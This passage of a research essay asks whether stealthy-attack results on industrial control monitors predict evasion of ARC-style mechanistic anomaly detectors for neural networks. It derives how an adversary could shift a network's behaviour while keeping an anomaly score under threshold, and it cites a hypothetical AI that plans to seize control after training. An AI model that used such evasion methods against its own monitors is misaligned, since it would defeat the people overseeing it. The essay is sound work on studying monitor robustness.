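# Whether stealthy-attack results from control systems predict evasion of explanation-based anomaly detection in neural networks

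## Two kinds of monitor and the comparison between them

Water works, power grids and factories often have a monitor that compares sensor readings with the predictions of a mathematical model of the equipment. The difference is the residual, and a large residual raises an alarm. Control theorists have proved that an attacker who knows the model can often do damage, such as overflowing a water tank, while the residual stays small. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar monitor for neural networks. It checks whether a network produced an output for its usual reason, and it gives each input an anomaly score. The question is whether an adversary can likewise make a network misbehave while the anomaly score stays low.

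### Residuals, thresholds and false alarms

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a feedback control system as having four parts. The plant is the physical process, such as a tank of water. Sensors measure the plant and send a reading $y_k$ at each time step $k$. A controller turns the readings into commands $u_k$, such as "open the inlet valve", and actuators (valves, pumps, motors) carry them out. The monitor is outside this loop and receives both the readings and the commands.

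To judge a reading, the monitor needs a prediction. Engineers derive one from the laws of physics or fit one to past data, and a common form is linear:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + \text{noise}, \qquad y_k = C x_k + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant, which the sensors may reveal only in part. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ how commands move it, and $C$ how it shows up in the readings. The monitor estimates the state from past readings and commands, computes the reading $\hat{y}_k$ it should see next, and subtracts: $r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$ is the residual. For a water tank, Urbina and colleagues needed little more than conservation of water. With one step per second, the level $h$ obeys

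$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k}{\text{area of the tank}}$$

where $Q^{\text{in}}$ and $Q^{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If the inlet is open, the outlet is shut and the reported level does not rise, the residual grows. It does not reveal whether a valve broke, a sensor broke or somebody interfered.

*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure geometrically. For a linear plant without noise, all the histories of commands and readings that the healthy plant could produce form a flat surface inside the space of all conceivable histories. For example, if the healthy plant obeys $dy/dt + y = u$, the quantity $r = dy/dt + y - u$ is zero everywhere on the surface and non-zero off it, so it serves as a residual. A residual monitor therefore tests whether the observed history belongs to the healthy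 set. It detects a fault that moves the history off the surface but misses anything that leaves the history on it, regardless of what is happening inside the plant.

Real sensors are noisy and real models are somewhat wrong, so the alarm threshold has to be above zero. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Urbina and colleagues point out that counting only false alarms or only missed attacks says little about a monitor, because a rule that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and a rule that raises one at every step misses no attack. They also measure the average time between false alarms instead of the false-alarm rate, which is the share of checks on a healthy plant that set off the alarm. A rate of 0.1 per cent might mean one false alarm a day or one a minute, depending on how often the monitor checks, and where attacks are rare, even a low rate can make nearly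 every alarm a false one.

The simplest test looks at one residual at a time and raises an alarm when $|r_k|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Other tests have a memory. The cumulative-sum test, CUSUM, keeps a running total

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

that starts at zero. Engineers set the constant $\delta$ a little above the usual size of the residual, so that the total hovers near zero in normal operation and climbs only when deviations persist. The alarm goes off when the total passes its own threshold.

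Engineers developed these methods to detect broken equipment. Sheikhi and colleagues now include stealthy adversarial manipulation in their definition of a fault, but Urbina and colleagues stress that a random failure tends to drive the score up, whereas an attacker who knows the test can hold it just below the threshold. They demonstrated this on a water-treatment testbed whose tank overflows at 1.1 metres. When a falsified level reading dropped instantly from 0.5 to 0.1 metres, the controller began to fill the tank, but the jump violated the conservation equation and the residual rose far above the threshold. When the false reading stayed close to what was physically possible, the tank overflowed and the one-at-a-time test raised no alarm.

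CUSUM caught that second attack. An attack mild enough to escape CUSUM as well could no longer overflow the tank, and a threshold that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill. The existence of an attack below the threshold therefore doesn't show how much damage it can do, which depends on the test. Urbina and colleagues propose rating a detector by weighing the worst damage an undetected attacker can do against the time between false alarms. The usual detection rate is useless for this purpose because it is zero by definition when the attacker stays undetected.

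An attack is *undetectable* if the monitored signals are exactly what some normal operation would produce, and *stealthy* if it changes them too little to raise the alarm rate noticeably. *Regret-Optimal Defense Against Stealthy Adversaries* (2024) covers both cases with one parameter, $\alpha$, an upper bound on the squared distance between the plant's output with and without the attack. At $\alpha = 0$ the detector's output stays at zero, and for larger $\alpha$ it stays below a threshold.

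### The diamond in the vault

The proposal for neural networks comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) introduces it with a thought experiment. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents about the world.) A diamond lies in a vault under several cameras, and a neural network is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose actions that keep the diamond safe. But the cameras may show a diamond either because it is there or because someone tampered with them. A network that predicts well will predict the same footage in both cases, so a residual monitor, which compares the predictions with the footage, would detect nothing wrong.

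Stealthy attacks on control systems have happened in practice. Urbina and colleagues recount that in the Stuxnet sabotage, a compromised controller drove rotors far above and below their intended speeds while reporting normal operation to the control centre.

ARC proposes to examine *why* the network predicts the picture. The owner first assembles a trusted set of cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. On this set the predictions follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the object looks the same from one moment to the next. ARC wants to explain this pattern in terms of the network's weights and inputs, without reference to its training. If the network contains something like a simulation of physics, the explanation might be that the picture stays the same because the cameras pick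 up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change between frames.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave a numerical example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. In the example, a weight sensor supplements the camera, and a diamond is present half the time, so each sensor registers a diamond in half of all cases. If the sensors were independent, both would register a diamond together in a quarter of cases. They do so in half because the diamond causes both readings.

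When a new input arrives and the network again predicts a diamond on camera, the monitor has to check whether the old explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture is unchanged, but the explanation breaks at an identifiable step. The arrangement of atoms has changed, and the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the look of the original. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation breaks where light from the diamond is supposed to reach the lens. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation, because diamonds normally stay as they are when small disturbances cannot rearrange their atoms, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement.

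Let $f$ be the network together with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted picture shows a safe diamond. On the trusted set, $f(x)$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and the explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input $x^*$, the monitor estimates how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons capture, and it assigns a higher anomaly score when they capture less. ARC has a specific rule for this estimate, which works with partial explanations.

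Mechanistic anomaly detection checks how the network handles an input, whereas ordinary anomaly detection checks the input itself. Xu's example of the ordinary kind is a factory that holds back any widget lying more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Either method can flag a case that the other passes. For example, a network that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than it ever saw in training. The input is unusual, but Xu would not want an alarm if the network adds the numbers by the same algorithm. Conversely, an innocuous-looking input may set off a mechanism that played no part in the trusted cases.

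Whether two behaviours share a mechanism can be less clear than in these examples. Filan asked Xu about an AI that plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then seize control. If training covers only the first 40 days, one could say that the mechanism does not change on day 50, since the AI has run the same date check every day. Xu replied that an explanation of the good behaviour in training must contain the step "this check always comes out the same way". That step is false on day 50, so the monitor should raise an alarm.

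The same strictness produces false alarms. A network that saw only dates before 2024 in training will harmlessly break a similar step on January 1, 2024. Xu thinks this is manageable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. He estimates a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million with a million trusted examples, and a lower rate with more. That estimate is reasonable for any single rare mechanism, but if there are very many rare, harmless ones, the chance of encountering at least one new one can be much higher. Filan raised a related worry about news events unlike anything in the first million samples.

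When the world changes, Xu's estimate no longer applies. ARC concedes that a monitor whose trusted set contains no attempted robberies might flag a clever, successful defence of the diamond just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the vault for any reason at all. He said the main risk to the programme was that it might be impossible to make this distinction precise.

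ARC also wrote in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". Detectors that researchers have actually built use cruder substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt carried one group of names and by a faulty rule of thumb when it carried another. Their trusted set held easy questions with names from the "correct" group. The test set held hard questions with unfamiliar names from both groups, and the detector had to pick out the cases where the model was using the faulty rule. One of their standard detectors records the network's internal activations $a$ on the trusted set, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in each layer, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance,

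$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

which is the distance from the trusted average in units of the trusted set's own spread. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. On the non-arithmetic tasks with Llama, average performance was always below 0.8, and often near chance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every anomalous input scored higher than every normal one.

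A detector like this is closer to a residual monitor than to ARC's ideal. It uses a centre, a spread, a distance and a threshold, but contains no explanation of why the activations take the values they do. The comparison with control systems may well give different results for existing monitors and for the one ARC hopes to build.

### The two side by side

| | Residual monitor | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
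|---|---|---|
| What the monitor models | The physical behaviour of the plant | The network's computation on the trusted set |
| What it measures | The gap between sensor readings and predictions | How much of an output the normal reasons fail to explain; in practice, often the distance of activations from trusted ones |
| What counts as normal | Any history of commands and readings that a healthy plant could produce, within noise | An output that arises for the same reasons as on the trusted set |
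| What the attacker can touch | Sensor readings, actuator signals, sometimes the controller | Inputs; sometimes the training data or weights, as with a backdoor (a change that makes the network misbehave on inputs carrying a particular trigger) |

ARC also considers a network that developed its own aims during training. This case has no outside attacker for the last row to describe.

Urbina and colleagues observed that an attacker who knows the test can keep the monitored statistic below any threshold. The argument for extending the control results to neural networks is that an anomaly score is also compared with a threshold, so an adversary who knows the monitor should be able to make a network misbehave while keeping the score low.

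The case against predicting evasion from stealthy-attack results starts from ARC's suggestion that it may be impossible in principle for the diamond to be stolen and still appear on camera for the normal reason. If that is right and the explanation is good, misbehaviour cannot occur with a low score, because the score measures departures from the normal reason.

No published work appears to test one position against the other. Research on stealthy attacks continues within control theory. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) derives optimal attacks for linear plants, and its review of earlier work covers neural networks as tools for detecting attacks. Johnston and colleagues' models followed a faulty rule, but nobody was trying to hide this from the detectors. EleutherAI, the research group where two of the three work, reports that detectors based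 on activations can spot adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) in ordinary image models, though not in models hardened against such inputs. Those examples target the classifier, not the detector. The *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* from EleutherAI's interpretability team states that the team did not test whether its detectors would withstand an adversary. Anyone who wants an answer has to infer it from theorems about plants, arguments about explanations and experiments on other monitors of neural networks.

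## What control theory proves about attacks that leave residuals small

The case for evasion rests on theorems about physical plants. Some cover attacks that leave the residual unchanged, and others cover attacks that change it by less than the noise does. The simplest theorem concerns a monitor that checks one moment at a time.

### Sensors that agree on a wrong value

The operators of a power grid cannot directly measure every quantity that describes its condition, so they estimate these quantities from a larger number of meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extend a result they first published in 2009. They start from the equation

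$$z = Hx + e$$

where $x$ holds the $n$ unknown quantities, $z$ the $m$ readings and $e$ the errors of the meters. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Because the meters err, no estimate fits all the readings exactly. The control centre takes the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits best in the least-squares sense, with more weight on the more accurate meters. The residual is the misfit that remains, $z - H\hat{x}$, and the control centre suspects bad data when its length exceeds a threshold.

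Suppose that an attacker adds false data $a$ to the readings, and that $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$. The control centre then receives

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

The attacked readings are the ones that the same meters, with the same errors, would have given if the true state had been $x + c$. The estimate moves by $c$ but the residual does not change, so a stricter threshold doesn't help detect the attack, and the attacker can make $c$ as large as they like.

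For example, three equally accurate thermometers in one tank might read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 degrees. Here $H$ is a column of three ones, the best estimate is the average, 10, and the residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0. If the attacker adds 2 to all three readings, the estimate becomes 12 but the residuals don't change. If the attacker adds 2 to the first reading alone, the estimate rises to about 10.67 and the residuals become about 1.43, −0.77 and −0.67. The length of the residual then rises from 0.14 to 1.76, enough to exceed any sensible threshold.

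Adding 2 to the readings of two thermometers also leaves a large residual. Its three values are about 0.77, 0.57 and −1.33, and the largest in magnitude belongs to the unaltered thermometer, so an operator who discards the worst-fitting reading would discard the only correct one. Power engineers knew that correlated errors cause this problem and developed methods to handle them. Liu and colleagues point out that all those methods first use the length of the residual to decide whether anything is wrong, so an attack of the form $Hc$ never triggers them.

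Controlling more than $m - n$ meters is always enough for the attack. For the tank, $m - n$ is 2, so the attacker needs all three thermometers. On a real grid, far fewer may be enough, because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. The resulting damage is less certain, because it depends on what the operators do with the estimate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced staff may notice something odd.

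### Monitors that follow the plant over time

The thermometer test also misses a cruder attack. If somebody secretly heats the water by 2 degrees, all three thermometers correctly read about 12 and agree as closely as before. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that, in general, a monitor that ignores how the plant changes over time can detect some attacks on the readings but none on the plant itself.

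A dynamic monitor is harder to evade because it models how the plant changes from one moment to the next. Suppose the tank loses a tenth of its excess warmth every minute. A constant false offset of 2 degrees no longer fits the model, because water that really was 2 degrees warmer would cool. The offset has to shrink at the same rate, from 2 to 1.8 to 1.62 degrees and so on. The readings then exactly match those of a tank that was not under attack and started 2 degrees warmer.

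Pasqualetti and colleagues turn this into a criterion. Let $y(x_0, u, t)$ be the output at time $t$ of a plant that starts in state $x_0$ under an attack $u$. The attack is undetectable exactly when

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

for some pair of starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$. In words, the outputs match those of an unattacked plant that started from another state. A monitor with no independent information about the starting state has no grounds for an alarm.

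In a linear plant the effects of the starting state and of the attack simply add up, so one can subtract the healthy run from the attacked one. What is left is a run that starts at $x_1 - x_2$, moves under the attack, and has zero output at every moment. Control engineers call such hidden motion the zero dynamics of the plant. For a plant that moves in steps, it exists when there are a number $s$, a non-zero state $x$ and an input $g$ with

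$$(sI - A)x - Bg = 0, \qquad Cx + Dg = 0$$

The matrices $A$ and $C$ are as before, while $B$ and $D$ now describe where the attacker's signals enter the plant and the readings. The number $s$ is an invariant zero, which means that an input multiplied by $s$ at each step can change the state while its effects on the sensors cancel.

A made-up plant with two quantities shows the cancellation. A sensor measures $p$ and nothing measures $q$:

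$$p_{k+1} = 0.5\,p_k + q_k + u_k, \qquad q_{k+1} = 0.5\,q_k - 0.7\,u_k$$

Without any input, both quantities fade to zero. But suppose $p$ starts at zero and the input always equals $-q_k$. The input then cancels the effect of $q$ on $p$, so the reading stays at zero. The unmeasured quantity follows $q_{k+1} = 0.5\,q_k + 0.7\,q_k = 1.2\,q_k$ and grows by 20 per cent a step. The factor 1.2 is the invariant zero. If the input raised $q$ by 0.7 instead of lowering it, the factor would be $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, and $q$ would shrink to nearly zero within a few steps. So an undetectable attack can be nearly harmless. Whether it does lasting damage depends on the size of the zero, which is a property of the plant and of where the attacker's input enters it.

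The same algebra gives the minimum number of signals an undetectable attack must alter. Against a monitor that checks each moment separately, the attacker must alter every reading that the faked change of state would affect. Against a dynamic monitor, the attacker must also interfere wherever the faked motion violates the plant's dynamics, so the minimum is at least as high as for the first monitor. An earlier paper, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), contains the same link to invariant zeros for electricity grids and reports that a dynamic detector does better than a static one and may need fewer measurements.

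### Replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks

Researchers have named several ways of meeting the criterion. *Attack Models and Scenarios for Networked Control Systems* (Teixeira, Pérez and colleagues, 2012) classifies them by what the attacker already knows about the plant, which signals they can read, and which they can alter.

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records readings during normal operation and replays them to the control room while disturbing the plant. The attacker needs access to the signals but almost no knowledge of the plant. Watermarking can expose the attack by adding a secret test signal to the commands, because the recorded readings do not respond to that signal.

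In a *covert attack*, the attacker manipulates the plant through its actuators and subtracts the resulting change from the sensor readings. The attacker needs a detailed model of the plant to calculate that change accurately, as well as full access to the sensor and actuator channels.

A *zero-dynamics attack* works like the input in the example with $p$ and $q$. The attacker feeds the actuators a signal whose effects cancel at the sensors. The attacker needs a good model of the system but doesn't need to forge readings, because the true readings don't change.

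Teixeira and colleagues add the *bias injection attack*, which a monitor could detect in principle but which stays below the alarm threshold. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of the model and no information about the plant's current state.

The input of a harmful zero-dynamics attack has to keep growing, but a real valve can open only so far. *Passive Attack Detection for a Class of Stealthy Intermittent Integrity Attacks* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that avoids runaway growth by pausing and resuming, and presents a detector for it. Each time the attack resumes, it leaves a trace that is too small for an ordinary residual test. The detector calculates what change in the plant's state at an earlier time would have had the same effect. Disturbances fade in a stable plant, so a small trace now corresponds to a larger change further back, and the resulting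 residual grows with every new burst. A different detector may therefore catch an attack that the usual one misses, even though both use the same readings and commands.

### Noise as cover

The criterion about starting states is exact. It may seem too generous to the attacker, because a real monitor has usually been running long enough to have a good estimate of the plant's state when the attack begins, but noise makes this estimate less useful than it sounds.

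In the plant with $p$ and $q$, suppose the true values of both are zero when the attack begins. The attacker's input follows the growing pattern described above, starting at −0.01. The readings then match those of a healthy plant that started with $q$ at −0.01. They stay within 0.01 of zero and soon fade back towards it. Meanwhile, the true $q$ grows by about 20 per cent a step and is near 91 after 50 steps. A monitor with a perfect sensor and exact knowledge of the starting state would detect the initial 0.01, but sensor noise of a tenth of a degree or so would hide it. Lowering the noise helps little, because an attacker who starts at half the size needs only about four more steps to do the same damage.

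Pasqualetti and colleagues note that noise can only give the attacker more options. An attack that is undetectable on a noiseless plant remains undetectable on a noisy one, and the attacker can also use signals that look like ordinary noise. Likewise, in the power-grid simulations, an attacker who controls too few meters to inject an exact $Hc$ can still distort the estimate because the test tolerates some error.

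Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, separate these cases by how much the attack changes the residual. They call an attack strictly stealthy if the residual does not change and stealthy if the change stays within a fixed bound. As the bound shrinks towards zero, the alarm rate under attack approaches the ordinary false-alarm rate. They call a plant vulnerable if stealthy attacks can make the error in the operator's state estimate arbitrarily large, and invulnerable otherwise.

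Because the plant is linear, halving an attack halves both its effect on the residual and the damage it does. A plant that is vulnerable at one detection threshold is therefore vulnerable at every lower threshold. For such a plant, a tighter threshold slows the damage but does not limit how large it eventually becomes. The delay may still be very useful if somebody inspects the equipment every week.

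### What a fixed false-alarm rate buys

For a plant on which damage does have a ceiling, the ceiling depends on the test. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate it for two common ones. Both tests begin by condensing the residuals of all $m$ sensors into a single number,

$$d_k^2 = r_k^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} r_k$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residuals on a healthy plant. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance that Johnston and colleagues used to score a language model's activations, with the trusted average at zero.

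If the noise is Gaussian, $d_k^2$ on a healthy plant follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom and mean $m$. The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever $d_k^2$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, which can be calculated from the distribution for any desired false-alarm rate. With two sensors, a threshold of 4.6 causes false alarms at 10 per cent of checks, and a threshold of 9.2 at 1 per cent. The test checks each value of $d_k^2$ separately, so it raises no alarm even if the values stay just below the threshold for an hour.

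Here CUSUM, the running-total test, accumulates $d_k^2$ instead of $|r_k|$. Murguia and Ruths prove that the total stays bounded on a healthy plant if $\delta$ exceeds the number of sensors, and a value just above that number keeps the test as sensitive as possible.

An attacker who knows everything and can alter all the sensors can hold $d_k^2$ at $\theta$ under the chi-squared test for as long as the attack lasts without raising an alarm. Under CUSUM, the same attacker can avoid an alarm while making one larger push, until the total reaches its threshold, but can then sustain only $\delta$ per step.

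Whether these pushes accumulate depends on the plant. If nine tenths of an error survives each step, then a steady push of size $w$ adds up to at most $w(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10w$. If the whole error survives, or if it grows, the sum may have no limit. For a stable plant, Murguia and Ruths obtain long-run bounds on the estimation error that the attack causes:

$$\text{chi-squared: } K\sqrt{\theta}, \qquad \text{CUSUM: } K\sqrt{\delta}$$

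The factor $K$ depends on the plant and the estimator and is the same for both tests. The large initial push that CUSUM permits does not appear, because its effect fades.

The ratio of the two bounds is $\sqrt{\theta/\delta}$. With two sensors and $\delta$ close to 2, it is about 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 2.1 at 1 per cent and 3 at 0.01 per cent. The advantage grows as the operator demands fewer false alarms, because $\theta$ must rise while $\delta$ can stay the same. (Murguia and Ruths write that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large, apparently without taking the square root.)

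These are upper bounds on the damage, and an actual attack may do much less. The CUSUM bound also relies on a generous assumption, that the attacker knows the running total just before the attack, even though it is never sent over the network. An attentive operator could still notice an attack that causes no alarms, because a test that normally raises a false alarm every hundred checks would stop raising them. On an unstable plant, neither test gives an upper bound, and the estimation error can grow without limit and trigger no alarm.

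### Experiments on water plants and a simulated grid

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues examined whether tests with a memory keep their advantage beyond the mathematical analysis. They compared detectors on a water-treatment testbed, recordings from a working water utility and a simulated power grid. Their attacker knows the whole monitor and prepares a new attack for every threshold. They again rated detectors by the worst undetected damage, and the overflowing tank was one of their cases.

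Another stage of the testbed controls the water's acidity. A pump starts adding acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. A pH under 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. The team first tried simple attacks. When a false high pH reading kept the acid pump running, both kinds of test raised an alarm. When the pump kept running after a command to stop, but its status signal showed that it had stopped, only the test with a memory raised an alarm. Used with a simple linear model of the process, that test detected every attack in this first round.

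The adaptive attacker drove the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without triggering an alarm, even against a more elaborate linear model with CUSUM. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The quality of the model mattered because acidity responds to dosing in a strongly nonlinear way. Catching every attacker who ignored the monitor was therefore very weak evidence that the monitor would catch attackers who took it into account.

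To measure false alarms under realistic conditions, the team recorded over 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack a working utility, so they calculated how far an attacker could have falsified a signal within ten minutes. For the same time between false alarms, CUSUM again permitted less falsification than the one-at-a-time test. Modelling signals jointly reduced the possible falsification further. In one pair with a correlation of 0.9996, an attacker who falsified one signal had to keep it consistent with the other. This benefit assumes that the attacker controls only one of the two signals.

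The grid simulation concerned the frequency of the alternating current, which operators try to hold at 60 hertz. The test with a memory again did better, except at settings so sensitive that they gave a false alarm every few seconds. The choice of model mattered even more. A model that used both commands and readings limited the attacker about ten times as well as one that predicted readings from past readings alone.

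Urbina and colleagues also found that attacks on actuators are harder to keep undetected than attacks on sensors. An attacker who controls a sensor chooses the reading the monitor receives, and can set it exactly at the limit the test allows. An attacker who controls an actuator only influences the next reading, which in this case also depends on how much electricity consumers use in the next moment. The simulation modeled a worst case in which the attacker knew future demand perfectly. A real attacker would have to guess demand, and would have to be cautious or risk an alarm.

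Even with that foreknowledge, the damage depended on the ordinary controller. A proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. A proportional-integral controller also reacts to the accumulated error, so its correction grew the longer the deviation lasted. The monitor's model predicted the effect of this correction, and the attacker could stay below the threshold only by letting the attack fade to zero. The frequency eventually returned to 60 hertz, but the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin a generator. Attacks on sensors had the same lasting effect with either controller.

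The evidence on actuators comes from simulation, because rapid switching would have wrecked the testbed's pumps. It doesn't contradict the result that a zero-dynamics attack on actuators leaves no trace, because Urbina and colleagues list plants open to such attacks among the exceptions to their findings. On other plants, an attacker at the actuators has to contend with accurate sensor readings.

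### What the theorems assume

Before anyone applies these results to a neural network, four assumptions need checking.

- The attacker knows the model. Pasqualetti and colleagues grant knowledge of the plant's structure, its parameters and its full state at every moment, along with unlimited computing power. For the $Hc$ attack on a grid, the attacker needs the current layout, which changes with daily maintenance and which normally only the control centre has. Partial knowledge is sometimes enough, as bias injection shows.

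- The sensors measure few of the quantities that can move. In the example with $p$ and $q$, a trustworthy sensor on $q$ would expose the attack at once. If trustworthy sensors measured every quantity separately, the condition $Cx = 0$ would force $x$ to be zero, and there would be no hidden motion to exploit. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume fewer outputs than state variables.

- The attacker can forge the channels that matter. With control of all sensors and actuators, the attacker can take the plant anywhere while the residual stays at zero, apart from noise. Each channel out of the attacker's reach is a further reading to match or a lever the attacker lacks. A zero-dynamics attack needs no forged readings, but it does need the right actuators.

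- The dynamics are mostly linear. The proof about starting states subtracts one run from another, which works only if effects add up. Real power flow is nonlinear, and Liu and colleagues concede that attacks based on the linear approximation may have limited effect on large grids. Nonlinearity does not reliably favour the defender, though. Urbina and colleagues count highly nonlinear and chaotic plants among those on which attacks are hard to detect, because a monitor struggles to predict them too.

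## The case that the same weakness carries over to neural networks

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the anomaly score measures how far the network departs from the explanation, just as the residual in a control system measures how far the plant departs from its model. The score has far fewer values than the input. A modest colour photograph contains about 150,000 pixel values, and the monitor reduces the network's response to them to one number, or perhaps a few thousand. Many different changes to the photograph must therefore produce the same score, and an adversary needs only one that also changes the network's behaviour.

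### Changes that the score does not register

For small changes, linear algebra makes this argument precise. (The derivation is the author's own, not a published result.) Let $d$ be a small change to the $n$ numbers that make up the input. If the score and the behaviour both vary smoothly, then to first order

$$\text{change in score} = Jd, \qquad \text{change in behaviour} = g \cdot d$$

The matrix $J$ has one column for each input number and one row for each number in the score. "Behaviour" means a single quantity that the adversary wants to change, such as the network's confidence in a wrong answer. The vector $g$ lists how strongly each input number affects that quantity. The adversary needs an input change $d$ for which $Jd = 0$ but $g \cdot d \neq 0$.

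Whether one exists depends on the row space of $J$, which is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. If $g$ lies in the row space, then $g = J^{\top}c$ for some weights $c$, and

$$g \cdot d = c \cdot (Jd)$$

which is zero whenever $Jd$ is zero. No change that leaves the score alone can then move the behaviour. If $g$ lies outside the row space, it has a non-zero part $g_{\text{out}}$ that is perpendicular to every row. This part satisfies $Jg_{\text{out}} = 0$, while $g \cdot g_{\text{out}} = |g_{\text{out}}|^2 > 0$. A small change in the direction of $g_{\text{out}}$ therefore moves the behaviour and is invisible in the score to first order.

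Suppose a lender's network sets a credit limit from an applicant's income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both in thousands, and the score depends only on their sum, so $J = (1\;\;1)$.

- If the limit is $3x_1 + x_2$, then $g = (3, 1)$, which is not a multiple of $(1, 1)$. An applicant who reports one thousand more in income and one thousand less in savings leaves the score unchanged and raises the limit by two thousand.
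- If the limit is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, then $g = (2, 2)$, which is twice the row of $J$. Any false report that keeps the sum the same also keeps the limit the same.

In the first case, staying hidden reduces the effect the adversary can achieve. Among changes of a given size, the best hidden one has $|g_{\text{out}}|/|g|$ times the effect of the best unrestricted one, which is about 45 per cent here. This loss shrinks quickly as inputs grow. If the rows of $J$ pointed in directions unrelated to $g$, a score of 1,000 numbers on an input of 150,000 would reduce the effect by less than 1 per cent. A competent designer would choose much better rows, but would need to know what drives the behaviour to do so.

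The attack $a = Hc$ on power grids has the same structure. In the three-thermometer example, $J$ turns readings into residuals and $g$ averages the readings. Because $g$ is perpendicular to every row of $J$, keeping the residuals unchanged does not reduce the attacker's effect on the average.

A monitor can also record so much that $g$ is bound to lie in the row space. If it records every activation in a layer through which all information passes, the output depends on the input only through those activations, and nothing that moves the output can leave them all unchanged. But the score may still register some changes too weakly. Take the Mahalanobis distance with an alarm threshold $\tau$, and suppose that the behaviour is a weighted sum of the activations with standard deviation $\sigma$ on the trusted set. The largest shift in behaviour that stays within the threshold is

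$$\tau\sigma$$

If a layer has 4,096 activations that follow a Gaussian distribution on trusted inputs, a typical trusted input lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the average. The monitor's threshold must be at least that high to avoid constant false alarms. An adversary can then use the whole permitted distance in one direction and move the behaviour by 64 standard deviations, if some input produces the necessary activations. The ordinary variation of the activations hides this stealthy attack, much as sensor noise hides attacks on plants.

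This argument holds only locally, unless the functions are linear. A larger change can alter $J$ itself, and second-order effects may raise the score. In an extreme case, an input's activations lie exactly at the trusted average, where the squared distance is at its minimum. No change then has a first-order effect on the score, but any change that moves the activations still raises it. The adversary can tolerate some increase, however, because the score only has to stay below the threshold.

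The algebra narrows the dispute to whether the score covers everything that drives the behaviour. The main reply to the case for evasion is that a complete explanation would cover it. Some existing detectors may come fairly close for particular attacks. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), a preprint on systems that predict future video frames before they act, an attack lost about three quarters of its effect when it also kept a detector's score low. The remaining quarter went undetected, and a better attack might have kept more.

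### Neural perception in a control loop

The closest published theory, in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022), concerns plants whose controllers use both camera images and ordinary sensor readings. A neural network estimates part of the plant's state from the images, and an anomaly detector compares these estimates and the readings with a model of the plant. The attacker can alter both the images and the readings, and knows the plant's dynamics but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

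The stealth condition in this work doesn't depend on which detector the operator has installed. Let $p_{\text{FA}}$ be the probability that a detector raises an alarm in normal operation and $p_{\text{TD}}$ the probability that it does so under attack. An attack is stealthy with bound $\kappa$ if

$$p_{\text{TD}} - p_{\text{FA}} \le \kappa$$

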